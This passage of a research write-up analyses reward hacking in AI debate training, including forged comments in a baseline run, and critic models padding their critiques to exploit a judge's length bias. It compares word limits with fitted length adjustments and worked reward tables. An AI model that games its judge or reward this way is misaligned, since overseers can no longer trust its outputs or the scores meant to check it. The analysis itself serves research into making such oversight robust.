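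Differences in training also complicate the comparison with the baseline. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning can delay hacking even if the critic contributes nothing. If the policy's movement were proportional to the learning rate, a debate run would end up about as far along as the baseline was after a quarter as many steps. Forged comments were very common in the baseline shortly after that point.

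The weakened-judge experiment doesn't settle this, because only about a third of the training in a three-turn debate goes to first solutions, which slows the generator further. However, preliminary debates that allowed draws or used an untrained critic did about as well as the baseline or worse. This suggests that the trained opponent is part of the cause. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would be a simple way to check.

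### A word limit compared with a fitted adjustment

An adjusted verdict changes the debater's gain from padding to b − b-hat at every length, while a word limit leaves the gain at the full b below the threshold and applies a penalty only above it.

The next table shows how ten more words of padding change the critic's reward in an even debate, with b at 0.4 per 100 words. The adjusted verdict is converted back to a probability.

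| Reward | 60-word critique | 120-word critique |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| 100-word limit, charge of 0.002 per word | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| Fitted adjustment, b-hat = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted adjustment, b-hat = 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

A critic with only 60 words of substance still gains by padding up to the limit, but the limit caps the gain. At b = 0.4, a critique made entirely of padding would raise the chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 55% with a 50-word limit, 60% with a 100-word limit and 65% with a 150-word limit. If the judge's real bias is similar, these differences may be small enough to explain why the four runs looked alike.

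With the limit, the trainer doesn't need an accurate estimate of b. In this example, any penalty above 0.001 per word means that padding beyond the limit lowers the debater's reward. This also holds in lopsided debates, where padding gains less. Setting the penalty too high doesn't affect critiques within the limit, whereas an excessive b-hat encourages terseness at every length. The trainer still has to choose the limit, and beyond it the penalty applies to evidence as well as padding. An accurate adjustment would let a debater keep the full value of the evidence in a long critique.

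A trainer could add a fitted adjustment to this setup, but would have to handle unanimous votes, which have infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side. A six-to-two vote for the critic then counts as 6.5 to 2.5, or log-odds of 0.96. If the critique is 150 words longer than average and b-hat is 0.4 per 100 words, the adjustment subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds, and the critic's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.59. An eight-to-zero vote counts as 8.5 to 0.5, and the same adjustment lowers the reward from 1 to 0.90.

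### No debate run with a fitted adjustment

No preprint from June 2025 to October 2026 appears to describe a training run that uses a fitted length or style adjustment as the debaters' reward. Such a run could still have been described in a blog post or done inside a company. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reviews recent debate training, mentions no such adjustment, and describes preventing the exploitation of judges as an open challenge. Carro, Mester and colleagues limited their own debaters to 100 words per turn but did not train them.

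The closest match comes from ordinary training rather than debate. *Unlocking the Critic* uses the length-corrected score of a frozen critic, a model that scores answers, as the reward. When the researchers used the raw score, the policy learned to stop reasoning because shorter answers scored higher. They therefore estimate how the score changes with length, separately for correct and incorrect answers, and subtract that effect. This preserves the average difference in score between correct and incorrect answers.

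The researchers warn that the policy can exploit any length effect left after the correction, and that the strength of the correction determines whether answers get longer or shorter. This agrees with the b − b-hat formula, but they observed it in a model with no opponent.

The same idea could improve an estimate of b-hat for critics. On questions with known answers, a trainer could fit the effect of critique length separately for correct and wrong solutions. If critics write more when they have found a real error, separate fits would keep the regression from counting correct rejections as length bias. Among the wrong solutions, length would still be partly confounded with evidence.
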